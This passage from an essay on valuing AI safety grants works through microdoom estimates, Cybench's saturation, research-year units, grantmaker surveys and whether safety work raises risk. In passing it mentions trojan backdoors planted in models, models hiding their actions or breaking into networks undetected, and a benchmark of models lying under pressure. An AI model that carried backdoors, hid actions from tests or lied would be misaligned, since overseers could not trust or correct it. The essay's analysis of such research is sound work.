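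The second example introduces the question of credit. A handheld X-ray device can detect lead in paint quickly and cheaply, and the grant would pay a nonprofit to develop a standard method for using it. Staff gave the method a 50% chance of becoming a published reference. They assumed that adopting countries would account for 20% of the lead exposure in low- and middle-income countries, that paint causes 5% of that exposure, and that testing would remove 32% of the exposure from paint there. Multiplying the four figures gives a 0.16% fall in total exposure, worth 3.65 billion units a year.

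The device has no effect unless regulators enforce the rules and advocates press them to do so. Staff therefore assigned only 10% of the benefit to the development of the method, and 80% of that to Open Philanthropy. They then multiplied by eight because they expected the grant to bring the method forward by eight years. This gives 2.3 billion units for a project costing about $350,000, or about 6,500 units per dollar. The return stays above 2,000 units per dollar if any single input is set to the pessimistic end of its range, and falls to about 540 if all of them are.

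The two calculations treat other people's contributions differently. For the drug, staff kept the whole benefit and divided it by everybody's costs, while for the lead paint, they subtracted the regulators' and advocates' share of the benefit and left out their costs. Either method is reasonable, but using both for the same contributor would discount the grant twice. The 80% in the lead paint calculation may do this. If it stands for other donors who pay part of the $350,000, staff have subtracted those donors' share of the benefit but still counted their money as a cost.

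### The imagined tool, step by step

Both health calculations estimate the chance that the work succeeds, how widely people adopt the result, its effect where they do, and how many years sooner it arrives, and both allow for other contributors. A calculation for an AI safety tool needs the same parts, plus the chance that the tool will still be in use when it matters. A proven drug usually keeps working, but a test of dangerous abilities can become too easy for new models.

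Every input in the following calculation is invented to show the arithmetic. A real evaluator would have to defend each number.

| Step | Invented input | Running result |
|---|---|---|
| The team builds a tool that works | 30% | 30% |
| A frontier developer or a regulator adopts it | 20% | 6% |
| It is still in use when dangerous models arrive | 50% | 3% |
| Risk on the route to catastrophe that the tool addresses | 2 percentage points, or 20,000 microdooms | 600 microdooms |
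| Relative fall in that risk when the tool is in use | 1% | 6 microdooms |
| Counterfactual adjustment | 0.3 | 1.8 microdooms |

At $300,000, the grant costs about $167,000 per microdoom. This is fairly close to the $267,000 median of the SoGive model in the previous section, but the agreement isn't evidence for either figure, because the inputs here are invented and others would have given a very different price.

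The 20% is the chance that a frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable models) or a regulator adopts the tool if it works. Each later percentage is also conditional on the earlier steps succeeding.

The fourth input is smaller than the total risk from AI because no tool addresses every source of that risk. An evaluator might put the total at 10% and suppose that a fifth of it comes from models whose ability to break into networks or hide their actions goes unnoticed before release. A tool that tests for these abilities can reduce only that fifth. It would not reduce the risk that a government knows how dangerous a model is and uses it to seize power.

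The 1% is hard to judge because it combines three probabilities. The tool has to reveal a danger that other tests missed, the company has to respond with a delay or with safeguards that work, and competitors must not release an equally dangerous model in the meantime. If the chances are 10%, 50% and 20%, the product is 1%. An evaluator who thinks only about how good the tests are will probably choose a much higher number, because they will leave out what companies do afterwards.

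A research paper usually needs an extra step, in which someone turns the finding into something a developer can use. Suppose the $300,000 had paid for a paper on detecting hidden behaviour, with the same chance of reaching a sound result and a 25% chance that another team then builds a usable method from it. With the other inputs unchanged, the paper would avert 0.45 microdooms at about $667,000 each, not counting the other team's spending.

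The tool's cost per microdoom also leaves out what other people spend. If a company that adopts the tool spends $1 million running the tests and adding safeguards, the 6% chance of reaching that stage adds $60,000 to the expected cost, raising the cost per microdoom from $167,000 to $200,000.

### Missing steps and double discounts

An evaluator can accept all six inputs and still reach very different answers by leaving out a step or applying one twice:

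| Calculation | Microdooms averted | Cost per microdoom |
|---|---|---|
| All steps, each applied once | 1.8 | $167,000 |
| Forgets that the tool may be out of use | 3.6 | $83,000 |
| Forgets adoption | 9 | $33,000 |
| Uses all AI risk (10%) in place of the risk on one route | 9 | $33,000 |
| Applies the counterfactual adjustment twice | 0.54 | $556,000 |

The most expensive of these results costs about 17 times as much as the cheapest. Even experienced evaluators can easily forget to account for adoption when they start from an applicant's description of what the tool would do in a company's release process.

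Double discounts are harder to spot because one of the discounts is already included in an input. Someone may set the relative reduction at 1% instead of 3% because other tests would catch most of the same models. Multiplying by 0.3 for the same reason then counts those tests twice. A similar mistake is to ask an expert for the chance that a developer will be using the tool in three years and enter the answer, say 6%, as the adoption step. That answer already allows for the chance that the tool never works, so the separate 30% for whether it works should be removed. Writing down what each number assumes next to it prevents most of these mistakes.

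A chain can also understate the benefit by following only one path. Some developers who don't adopt the tool may still copy its published tasks into their own tests. Suppose that happens in 10% of the cases where nobody adopts the tool directly. The adoption step then rises from 20% to 28%, and the total from 1.8 microdooms to about 2.5. Splitting the chain into more steps makes this problem worse, because each new step adds another discount while the estimate still leaves out other paths to the same result.

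### Which steps a funder can check

A funder can check some of these steps within a few years. Once the grant ends, the funder can see whether the team built a working tool. Developers publish reports on their tests, and these often show whether a developer has adopted the tool or stopped using it. A funder can also ask which other teams were building something similar. But the size of the risk on a particular route, and the fraction of it that the tool removes, remain matters of judgement even after the tool has been in use for years.

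Forecasters can estimate the probabilities of the checkable steps before the funder pays. In August 2026, the donor who judges impact by whether an outsider takes a costly, publicly documented action tried this with 18 open AI safety proposals. For each proposal, an AI forecaster estimated the probability of a concrete outcome by the end of 2028 if the donor gave none, part, or all of the requested sum. It ran an average of 78 searches per proposal and did not contact the applicants. The donor works for the company that makes the forecaster.

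Five of the results show the range:

| Organisation | Outcome by the end of 2028 | Full request | Chance with no donation | Chance with full donation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 250 parliamentarians from G7 countries other than the US appear on its campaign statements | $1 million | 39% | 70% |
| Apart Research | Two unaffiliated safety organisations build on or cite its new research | $820,000 | 37% | 59% |
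| Transluce | Two frontier developers or government institutes document its tools in official tests | $1.96 million | 21% | 31% |
| AI Safety Camp | Recognised safety organisations adopt two of its outputs | $50,000 | 16% | 26% |
| Timaeus | Two unaffiliated safety organisations use or extend its methods | $589,000 | 46% | 49% |

The donor cares about the gap between the last two columns. Comparing the outcome with and without the money isolates what the money changes, and allows for other donors who may step in if this one gives nothing. A project's chance of success if a careful donor funds it would be misleading on its own, because careful donors choose promising projects, so the donation is partly a sign of quality. Timaeus has a better chance of reaching its outcome than Transluce does, but the forecaster expected the donation to make less difference to Timaeus.

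We can't rank the proposals by risk reduced from these gaps alone, because they leave out the steps from each outcome to lower risk. A donation to either Transluce or AI Safety Camp raises the chance of its outcome by 10 percentage points, at about $196,000 a point for Transluce and $5,000 for AI Safety Camp. But two government institutes running a tool in official tests is a different outcome from two safety groups adopting something made at a camp.

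An evaluator can, however, use the forecasts to check the first part of a chain. Transluce's outcome is close to the success and adoption steps of the imagined grant, where $300,000 buys a 6% chance of both. That is $50,000 per percentage point, or $167,000 after the counterfactual adjustment. The forecast for Transluce already allows for other donors but not for rival tools, so the comparable price for the imagined grant is between those two figures, which are both below Transluce's $196,000. Transluce's outcome is also stricter, since it requires two users, but an evaluator who saw this forecast would still want a reason to expect a small new team to be cheaper.

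By 2029 anyone will be able to look up which of the 18 outcomes happened and check whether the probabilities were roughly right as a group. But they won't be able to check the gaps between the probabilities at different funding levels, because each project will have received only one amount of money.

### Cybench, from the grant to the system cards

Cybench is a good case for following the steps in retrospect because its funding and use are both documented. Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University LLM Cyberoffense Benchmark* describes a $2,937,000 grant for a project led by the computer scientist Percy Liang to benchmark how well AI agents can carry out cyberattacks. Good Ventures' *Stanford University — LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark* dates the award to July 2024. Neither notice mentions Cybench, but the Cybench paper appeared a month later, with Liang as last author, and acknowledged Open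 Philanthropy's funding. The grant may also have paid for other work, so Cybench did not necessarily cost the full amount.

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) contains 40 tasks from four hacking competitions. In each, an AI agent must find a weakness in a computer system and exploit it to retrieve a secret piece of text. The researchers measured a task's difficulty by how long the first human team took to solve it, which ranged from 2 minutes to nearly 25 hours. Of the eight models they tested, the best could solve only tasks that had taken people 11 minutes or less, unless the researchers broke the task into smaller questions. The harder tasks left plenty of room for improvement, and the researchers wrote that the benchmark was "intended to remain relevant for years to come".

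So the work succeeded, and developers and the British and American government institutes quickly adopted it. Anthropic gave it a section in the November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5. A system card is a developer's published report on a model's abilities and safety tests.

Cybench stopped being useful sooner than its creators had hoped. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February, reports an average success rate of 93% on a single attempt, up from 79% for Opus 4.5 and 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. With 30 attempts at each task, Opus 4.6 solved every task that Anthropic ran. Anthropic declared the benchmark saturated, meaning that scores were too close to the maximum to show further progress. In April, it reported that Claude Mythos Preview had solved all 35 tasks it tried on every attempt, and judged Cybench no longer informative enough about the best models.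 Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, has sections on four other cyber tests but none on Cybench.

Cybench therefore gave Anthropic a useful measure of its best models for about 18 months after publication. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, quoted in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), warned more generally that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months". A saturated test can also mislead. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, many of the benchmarks people first used to compare Mythos Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were close to their maximum scores, which helped hide how much better the released version of Mythos Preview was at turning software flaws into working attacks.

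The steps from use to lower risk are harder to document. In February 2026, Anthropic introduced faster detection of cyber misuse with Opus 4.6 and said that it might block malicious traffic in real time. In April, it restricted Mythos Preview to selected partners, who would use it to secure their systems. But Anthropic based the February safeguards on a combination of its tests, internal experience and intelligence about real attackers. Its safety policy at the time set no formal threshold for cyber abilities, so no Cybench score could have triggered a safeguard automatically. By April, Anthropic was paying more attention to how well the model found and exploited flaws in real software.

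The documents show that Anthropic used Cybench and later strengthened its safeguards, but not whether it would have acted later or less firmly without the benchmark. Anthropic had also developed harder challenges with outside experts, and used Cybench mainly for general coverage and for comparison with other models. Zhang and colleagues noted in 2024 that the British institute and OpenAI already had similar tests, though others could not run them. An evaluator would have to give Cybench less credit because of these alternatives, but some credit for being open to everyone.

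Such records can still change an estimate substantially. Suppose an evaluator had used the invented inputs for Cybench and then learned that the tool worked and that a frontier developer had adopted it. The first two steps would become certain, and the estimate would rise from 1.8 microdooms to 30. If the evaluator then learned that the tool had fallen out of use before the models it needed to catch appeared, the direct benefit would drop to zero, and only any contribution to later tests would remain.

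A company can also officially adopt a research tool without changing much. xAI (2025), Elon Musk's AI company, published a risk management framework with numerical thresholds for misuse and for loss of control over AI. The loss-of-control threshold was based on MASK, a benchmark that measures how often a model makes statements that contradict its own beliefs when pressured to lie. According to the rule quoted in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, xAI would accept a model for release if it was dishonest less than half the time on MASK. The post argues that the benchmark has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend, with disastrous results.

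xAI did not apply the rule strictly either. For its coding model Grok Code Fast 1, the company said that the MASK results raised no serious concern because it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. The framework made no exception for coding models, as *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out. On paper, MASK had achieved more than Cybench, since a developer had made a score on it a condition of release. If the critic is right, though, the risk on the route that it addresses is close to zero, and so is the whole product. An evaluator who wants the adoption step to mean something should define it as use that can change a decision, and should estimate separately how well the test measures the danger.

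### Speeding up a result before a deadline

Since Cybench has rivals, we also have to ask what a grant changes when somebody else would eventually have done the work. Open Philanthropy assumes that its research grants only bring forward technologies that would have existed anyway, by two to seven years in most of its calculations. The value of speeding up a treatment is easy to calculate. Each year gained lets one more year's patients receive it, so three years are worth about three times as much as one.

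The same multiplication gives the wrong answer for a catastrophe that can happen only once. Before the counterfactual adjustment, the imagined tool averts six microdooms, which assumes nobody else would ever have built it. An evaluator who copied the health method and multiplied six by two years of speed-up would get 12, twice the most the tool could avert.

What matters is whether the tool is ready before the models that it needs to catch. If it would have been ready in time anyway, finishing earlier adds nothing, and if it comes too late even with the grant, the money is wasted. The grant makes a difference only when dangerous models arrive between the two completion dates:

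**share of the tool's benefit due to the grant = chance that dangerous models arrive after the tool is ready with the grant, but before it would have been ready without it**

For example, suppose that the tool would be ready at the start of 2028 with the grant, and that dangerous models are equally likely to arrive in any of the ten years from 2028 to 2037. The grant's effect then depends on when an equivalent tool would otherwise have appeared:

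| Without the grant, an equivalent tool is ready | Share due to the grant | Microdooms averted | Cost per microdoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never, or after 2037 | 100% | 6 | $50,000 |
| Two years later | 20% | 1.2 | $250,000 |
| Three months later | 2.5% | 0.15 | $2 million |

These shares replace the earlier adjustment of 0.3, so an evaluator should not apply both. The shares also depend on when the evaluator expects dangerous models to arrive. Someone who sees a 60% chance that they arrive in 2028 or 2029 would credit the two-year speed-up with 3.6 microdooms, three times as much as someone who spreads the chance evenly over the decade.

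The dates also affect the 50% chance that the tool is still in use. That figure is an average over all ten years, but a new test is more likely to be in use in its first two years than in its ninth. If it is certain to be in use throughout 2028 and 2029, the 50% should become 100% for those years, and the two-year speed-up averts 2.4 microdooms, double the figure in the table. A benchmark that lasts about 18 months, as Cybench did, would cover most of those two years and almost none of the years after them.

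For a paper, the deadline applies to the whole line of work that follows from it. If a finding needs five more years of research before developers can use it, the paper has to appear at least five years before dangerous models arrive. Publishing it a year earlier may bring every later step forward too, but only if those steps were delayed by the lack of the paper. If they were delayed by the lack of better computers or access to stronger models, publishing earlier does not change the final date.

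Cyber tests probably belong near the bottom of the table. Axios reports that the testing company Irregular released a new benchmark of attack skills in June 2026, and that Wiz, Vals AI and others were developing similar ones. With so many teams working on them, a new cyber test may advance the field by only a few months. On these figures, a test for a danger no other team is studying could be worth 40 times as much, even with the same chances of success and adoption.

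## Stopping at an intermediate unit

A funder who distrusts the last steps of such a chain can measure each grant in a unit closer to its outputs, such as years of useful research, and use judgement to decide how much each year lowers the risk. NunoSempere recommends this and suggests counting quality-adjusted papers, research insights, policy engagement or mentoring. The method works if the chosen unit rises roughly in proportion to what the funder cares about.

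### Quality-adjusted research years

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that does safety research and recruits people into the field, published detailed models of this kind in 2023 to compare programmes for students and professionals, including courses, competitions and conference events. The models measure benefit in quality-adjusted research years, or QARYs. One QARY is 2,000 hours of present-day work by a research scientist who is of average ability among machine learning researchers, is at peak productivity and stays in the profession. The work must also be as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of making AI systems resist inputs designed to fool them.

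Other work gets a higher or lower weight. A professor's year counts as 10 scientist's years, and an engineer's or doctoral student's as 0.1. Research done next year counts for 20% less than research done now, on the grounds that early work on a young topic draws in other people and influences what they study. For each participant, the models calculate:

**QARYs = job weight × ability × the sum, over a career, of (time on research × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of staying in the field)**

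The models do this once with the programme and once without it, and the difference is the programme's benefit.

One of the programmes was the Trojan Detection Challenge, a prize competition at a leading machine learning conference. A trojan is a hidden behaviour that someone has planted in a model and that a particular input sets off. The Center built up its estimate in stages:

| Stage | QARYs |
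|---|---|
| About 200 entrants, each gaining 0.01 in relevance over 60 years | 120 |
| Weighted by job, since many entrants are engineers | 45 |
| With relevance estimated separately, and trojan research weighted at 10 | 360 |
| Discounted for productivity, people leaving the field, and delay | 26 |

The challenge cost $65,000, or $2,500 per QARY. Much of the benefit depends on a guess that the scientists, professors and doctoral students who entered would shift 2% of their later research to trojans.

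The Center considered basis points of risk and decided against them. It accepted that they would make programmes easier to compare, but using them would have required strong assumptions about how research leads to safety. The parts of a QARY are easier to check, since organisers can count the entrants and later see what they work on. Organisers can also find out sooner whether a change to the programme helped. However, QARYs can't value the work of people who don't do research, so a year's work by a politician, a lobbyist or a military leader counts as zero.

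### Why one scientist counts as 84 years

To put its results in context, the Center also estimated what the same kind of money would achieve if it paid talented people to study trojans directly:

| Programme | Cost | QARYs | Cost per QARY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social event at the NeurIPS conference | $5,200 | 150 | $35 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | $65,000 | 26 | $2,500 |
| One scientist for a year | $500,000 | 84 | $6,000 |
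| One doctoral student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | $29,000 |

A reader asked how one year of one scientist's work could come to 84 research years. The Center assumed a scientist ten times as able as the average, working on a topic ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness, which gives 100 before small discounts reduce it to 84. The student's figure is lower mainly because a student's year counts as a tenth of a scientist's and students are about half as productive as they will be at their peak. Another reader then searched the published code for the factor of ten in ability and found that every ability setting was one.

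The comparison depends heavily on the scientist's assumed ability. With a scientist of average ability, direct funding would cost about $60,000 per QARY, and the competition would look 24 times as cost-effective, rather than the published 2.4 times. The Center's estimate for the social event, which counted anyone who stayed longer than five minutes, also drew questions. One reader calculated that the event produced about half a QARY per guest, which seemed high for a party.

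The choice of relevance weights matters even more. The Center defines relevance as the rate at which it would trade an hour's work on one topic for an hour's work on another. For someone who wants to prevent a catastrophe, that rate has to reflect how much risk an hour on each topic removes. The evaluator no longer has to estimate how many microdooms a year of research averts, but still has to estimate how much more one topic averts than another. The Center modelled an imaginary prize much like the trojan competition, but with $15,000 less in awards and a topic weighted at 100, ten times the weight of trojans. It estimated 490 QARYs for the imaginary prize, compared with 26 for the trojan competition. According to the Center, switching between two plausible views of relevance could change a result more than a thousandfold.

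Research years from different models aren't interchangeable either. The student's career calculator counts quality-adjusted years, but it has no multiplier for relevance. Someone who entered the scientist's 84 QARYs there would be treating one year's work as equal to what about 84 experienced researchers do in a year.

### A unit for videos

Some projects produce almost no research, so they need a different unit. *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (Abramovitch and Austin, 2025) compares video channels by quality-adjusted viewer-minutes. These are the minutes watched, multiplied by three weights: how influential the audience is, how well the video conveys its message, and how close that message is to the one the evaluator wants to spread. Good channels delivered 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar. For comparison, paying people the average global income of about $6 an hour to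 watch would buy 10 unadjusted minutes per dollar.

One creator objected to a score of 18 and calculated 389, using much higher viewing figures and counting only the four weeks that a grant had paid for. Abramovitch accepted that some of the data might be wrong but defended counting unpaid weeks as a cost, because people can't work unpaid forever. An evaluator can check the viewing figures against records, and can choose one accounting rule for unpaid weeks and apply it to everybody. They also disagreed about the quality weights, which can't be checked against records.

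*Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos* argues that viewer-minutes are the wrong unit if the aim is to get people to act. A long video that entertains a large audience could score well without changing anybody's career or vote.

### Exchange rates from a survey

A funder who measures some grants in research years and others in viewer-minutes still has to compare them. In 2024 the blogger Scott Alexander asked readers with experience in AI alignment, and especially in AI grantmaking, how they would trade such goods against each other. *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* covers 61 responses. Alexander kept 50, and most of the other 11 came from people who had failed a question that checked whether they understood the task.

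Alexander asked respondents to value each good in extra technical alignment researchers graduating from a programme like MATS, rather than in dollars, because respondents might manage very different sums of money. They were to imagine a typical graduate, not the last one admitted. One good was $1 million for a smart grantmaker who shared the respondent's values. The median answers valued this at eight researchers, or $125,000 per researcher.

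Readers worked out other exchange rates from the medians. Expressed in new researchers, some of them are:

| Good | Value in typical new researchers |
|---|---|
| Typical policy person | 0.7 |
| AI journalist | 1.2 |
| Good video explainer | 2 |
| Academic in technical AI safety | 5 |
| Extraordinary policy person | 15 |
| Improving US AI policy by 5 percentage points | 65 |

The strongest objection was to the last row. At $125,000 each, 65 researchers are worth $8.1 million, and one reader found it absurd to value that sum the same as better AI policy in a country that can make binding rules for all the leading AI companies. Another reader mostly agreed, but pointed out that the best think tanks were asking for $2 million to $5 million and seemed influential. If $8 million could improve policy by that much, the money and the policy improvement would be equal in value.

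Nobody could settle whether a few dozen good video explainers were worth more than the 5% policy improvement, partly because the "5%" is hard to define. One reader first took it as a 5% gain in the government's competence on AI risk. The reader thought that competence was close to zero, and so concluded that the explainers would easily achieve more. The survey actually asked respondents to rank the possible US policies from worst to best and imagine the likely outcome moving from the 50th percentile to the 55th. That definition is clearer, but the value of the move depends on how much the policies in the middle of the ranking differ. The reader thought they differed little and still preferred the explainers, while someone who saw a large difference would choose the policy improvement.

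The price per researcher is also imprecise. A commenter familiar with MATS estimated that adding one person to a cohort actually costs a fifth to a quarter of $100,000, Alexander's rounded median. That lower figure may overstate MATS's value for money, because the extra person may be weaker than a typical graduate, and others have often paid for the reading groups and courses that prepared them. The same commenter thought that people who fit the survey's description of an exceptional researcher could differ in impact by a factor of more than 10,000.

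Alexander found that the answers ranged widely and recommended them only as a very rough starting point. Separating policy from technical respondents, or giving more weight to the most experienced, made little difference. There was therefore no simple split between the two professions, but a different 50 people might have produced quite different medians.

### Comparing things in pairs

Alexander's survey is a form of relative-value elicitation, in which people say how many of one thing they would accept in place of another. *A peek at pairwise preference estimation in economics* traces such questions back to 1927 and notes that they are harder to answer than questions about which of two things is better. But the answers also show how much better it is, which a funder needs to know when one grant costs ten times as much as another.

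*Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* (NunoSempere, 2022) tested how consistent the answers are by having six researchers compare 15 pieces of writing, ranging from a comment on an internet forum to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory. An app showed the researchers two works at a time, and they estimated how many times as valuable the first was as the second.

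The six researchers ranked the works in a fairly similar order but disagreed enormously about how much more valuable some were than others. For one researcher, the best work was about 130,000 times as valuable as the worst. For another, the ratio was about 4 trillion. Individuals also contradicted themselves. One valued a work at twice a second, the second at 100 times a third, and the third at twice a fourth. Those answers make the first work 400 times as valuable as the fourth, but when the app showed those two together, the researcher put the ratio at 33.

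NunoSempere combined conflicting answers using the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n answers. For 400 and 33 alone, that would be about 115. Averaging reduces random error, but it can't correct a belief that all the participants share. Each participant had also spent only an hour or two on the task.

In a follow-up, six people valued nine AI safety grants that Open Philanthropy had made in 2018. Most used two methods, and each person's two ranges for a grant often didn't overlap. After an hour's discussion, the group's final ranges mostly overlapped. The discussion may have spread useful facts, or some participants may simply have persuaded the others. They had also all received a briefing that included the organiser's opinions. The work took roughly three to five hours per grant, which would be feasible for a large funder.

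Ratios can preserve information that separate totals lose. Suppose two fellowships use the same methods and one trains twice as many people. An evaluator might think either could avert from 0.01 to 10 microdooms, and two ranges that wide don't show which is better. But whatever makes one fellowship worthless would make the other worthless too, so the larger one is worth about twice as much in every case. *Relative value functions* proposes storing estimates as ratios between items because a single standard unit discards what the items have in common.

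A scoring rubric keeps less information than either method. Suppose a funder scores each tool out of five for its team, importance, price and chance of adoption, and adds the scores. A tool with scores of 5, 5, 5 and 1 gets 16 points, the same as a tool with four 4s. If the 1 means that almost nobody will adopt the first tool, it is nearly worthless despite its other scores. The scale also compresses large differences, since a topic that matters a thousand times as much as another can get at most five times as many points for importance. NunoSempere notes that a project with the higher score may even be the worse one if the rubric gives too little weight to the factors that matter most.

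### When the exchange rate decides the grant

Suppose a funder has $300,000 and two proposals. One is the fellowship from the earlier example, which would add three researchers to the field. The other comes from a think tank that would use the money to bring two policy analysts into AI safety. The funder can count the people in each proposal without mentioning risk at all, but it can't choose between them without deciding how many researchers one analyst is worth:

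| Value of one analyst | Policy grant, in researchers | Training grant, in researchers | Better grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 researchers (the survey's median) | 1.4 | 3 | Training |
| 1.5 researchers | 3 | 3 | Equal |
| 3.5 researchers (five times the median) | 7 | 3 | Policy |

Someone who agrees that Alexander's respondents badly underrated policy could easily choose the last row. A funder who accepts the survey's figures could also prefer the policy grant. Respondents valued an extraordinary policy person at 15 researchers. If each analyst has a 6% chance of being extraordinary and is otherwise typical, each analyst's expected value is 0.94 × 0.7 + 0.06 × 15, or about 1.56 researchers, just above the break-even rate.

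For a funder who wants to reduce existential risk, the rate should equal:

**exchange rate = microdooms averted per analyst ÷ microdooms averted per researcher**

The funder again needs both conversion factors, but only their ratio. This makes the problem easier, because the size of the risk cancels out if analysts and researchers each remove some fraction of the same risk. Two people who put that risk at 50% and 1% can then agree on the exchange rate, and therefore on the grant.

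The risk reduced per person doesn't cancel out of a comparison between a training grant that produces researchers and a policy grant that produces analysts if the two groups work on different risks. Suppose the researchers try to prevent AI systems from pursuing goals of their own, the analysts try to prevent governments from using AI to seize permanent power, and each person removes the same fraction of the risk they work on. A funder who puts the first risk at 8% and the second at 2% would value an analyst at a quarter of a researcher and choose the training grant. A funder who reverses the two probabilities would value an analyst at four researchers and choose the policy grant, even though both funders agree on what fraction of the risk each person removes.

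The Center for AI Safety suggested that an organisation could set an exchange rate between QARYs and other goods. That would at least stop it from giving policy a high value in one decision and a low one in the next. Abramovitch and Austin hope eventually to compare videos with training, policy and research, and will need such rates too.

### When a funder can stop early

A funder doesn't need an exchange rate to choose between similar grants. If a second fellowship would add only two equally good researchers for the same $300,000, the first is better at any positive value per researcher. Different projects can also share the later steps that lead to reduced risk. Two tests of hacking skills may differ in their chances of adoption and in how long they stay useful, but if both reveal the same dangers to the same companies, the later steps multiply their value by the same amount and can't change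 which test ranks higher.

The Center for AI Safety measured programmes for students and for professionals in QARYs, but found that the discount rate could change which looked better. At its discount of 20% a year, one year of research today is worth six years of research done eight years from now, roughly when today's third-year undergraduates would finish a doctorate. Someone who thinks the best safety work must wait for more advanced models might instead value each year's research 20% more than the previous year's, which would make one year of research today worth only 0.23 years of research done eight years from now.

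Even for grants of different kinds, a rough exchange rate may be enough. If the think tank could bring in ten analysts for its $300,000, the policy grant would be the better choice at any rate above 0.3 researchers per analyst, including the survey's low median of 0.7. The funder could decide without knowing whether the true rate is 1 or 10.

A fixed budget also makes it easier to stop at an intermediate unit. A funder that has already set aside $300,000 for training only has to find the best fellowship. If it could instead save the money or spend it on another cause, it also needs a maximum price per researcher. At the survey's price of $125,000, the fellowship that adds three researchers is under the limit at $100,000 each, and the one that adds two is over it at $150,000 each. But Alexander's respondents set that price by asking what else a good grantmaker could do with $1 million, which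 requires comparing researchers with other uses of the money.

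## Allowing for grants that raise the risk

Paying $125,000 for another AI safety researcher makes sense only if the researcher lowers the risk. The calculations so far assume that a grant either lowers the risk or does nothing. Some people in the field think safety work can also make a catastrophe more likely. If they are right, the conversion factor can be negative, and when it is, a grant with more output raises the risk more.

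### How safety work could do harm

Michael Dickens, who has worked on cost-effectiveness models of existential risk, raised this objection to the student's career calculator. Dickens believes much past safety research did harm by making AI easier to sell. An AI system that follows instructions and rarely produces output that embarrasses its owner is safer to use but also a better product. If it sells well, its developer can afford to build more powerful systems sooner, which leaves less time to work out how to control them. Dickens would have preferred more theoretical research, which doesn't directly help anyone sell AI.

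An evaluator can convert lost time into microdooms. Suppose each extra year of preparation would lower the risk by one percentage point, or 10,000 microdooms. Bringing dangerous AI forward by a day then adds about 27 microdooms, or slightly more than one per hour. The imagined testing tool averts 1.8 microdooms, so speeding up AI by about an hour and a half would cancel its benefit. Nobody could detect a speedup that small. The one percentage point is invented, though, and someone who thinks extra time would help little would use a much lower figure.

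Dickens also suspects, with less confidence, that work on today's models crowds out more important research on AI far more capable than people. Suppose a fellowship moves a researcher from a project that would have averted three microdooms to one that averts one. The fellowship adds two microdooms, even though both projects are useful. The usual counterfactual adjustment leaves out this loss, because a discount between 0 and 1 accounts only for the same work happening anyway.

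NunoSempere worries more that warnings about AI becoming powerful enough to end humanity may also attract people who want that power for themselves. Members of the rationality community, a movement interested in clear reasoning and the dangers of AI, were involved in creating DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. NunoSempere thinks the success of these companies then drew in less principled imitators, and so isn't sure that the safety community's total effect has been positive.

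Safety work can also give false reassurance. Another reader of the student's calculator argued that even worthless research does harm because it takes up attention, and that exaggerated claims of progress create false hope. For example, if the imagined tool failed to detect that a model can hide its actions, a company might release the model when it would otherwise have delayed it.

### Whether funders can avoid the harm

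NunoSempere suggests that a funder could stick to work with little potential for harm, such as interpretability (the study of what happens inside an AI model). NunoSempere acknowledges that this would not stop safety work from drawing attention to AI. A funder could also accept that some grants will do harm and lower its estimates accordingly.

NunoSempere's other reply is that attention to AI no longer depends on safety researchers. This is persuasive, since investors already know that AI may be powerful. But it applies only to attention, and a new technique that makes models more useful can still speed up AI.

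The reply also separates the field's past effect from the effect of the next grant, which is what a funder needs to know. Even if the community did great harm by helping to start the leading AI companies, a new grant could still do good, because those companies already exist. A field with a good record could also have run out of safe projects. A verdict on the field's history is therefore less useful to a funder than either side might hope.

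Dickens and NunoSempere also disagree about which work is dangerous. NunoSempere considers technical safety research relatively harmless, and so included only its positive effects in the SoGive model. Dickens thinks that technical work on current models has done much of the damage. A funder who agrees with Dickens would need to subtract something for harm before using the SoGive figure for a technical grant.

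### The dispute over human feedback

Much of the argument about past harm concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare pairs of a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict which outputs they prefer, and developers train the first model to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. Christiano, Leike and colleagues developed it in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) to teach AI systems goals that are hard to write down. They used about 900 comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

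Ouyang and colleagues later applied the method to OpenAI's language model GPT-3, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Human raters preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The same training also made the models more truthful and less likely to produce toxic text. OpenAI then used the method for ChatGPT, whose success attracted a great deal of investment in AI.

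Paul Christiano, first author on the 2017 paper, defended this line of research in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that the research sped up AI only slightly, because developers could have made similar products with simpler methods, such as training models to imitate good answers. He also argued that avoiding the method might have led people to underestimate what models could do, with more abrupt progress later. Critics think human feedback contributed more to ChatGPT than Christiano does, and therefore blame it more for the race that followed.

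The raters' preferences can't settle this, because they show what the training did to a model, and the dispute is about what AI companies would have done if safety researchers hadn't worked on the method. If the companies would have found it a few months later, the harm is at most a few months of faster progress. If they would have found it almost at once, there was little harm, but safety researchers also deserve little credit for the model's better behaviour.

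Ren and colleagues studied the overlap between safety and capability more broadly in *Safetywashing* (2024). They gave each of dozens of language models a capability score based on standard ability tests, then checked how closely these scores correlated with the models' results on safety benchmarks. The correlation was about 0.8 (1 would be perfect) for TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. More capable models scored as less safe on a test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computers.

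These correlations show that a developer can improve its TruthfulQA score just by building a more capable model. A funder who rewards higher scores on such a benchmark may therefore pay for general progress in AI and record it as progress in safety. This is less likely with a benchmark on which more capable models do worse. The correlations don't show that safety research itself makes models more capable.

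### Rethink Priorities' model

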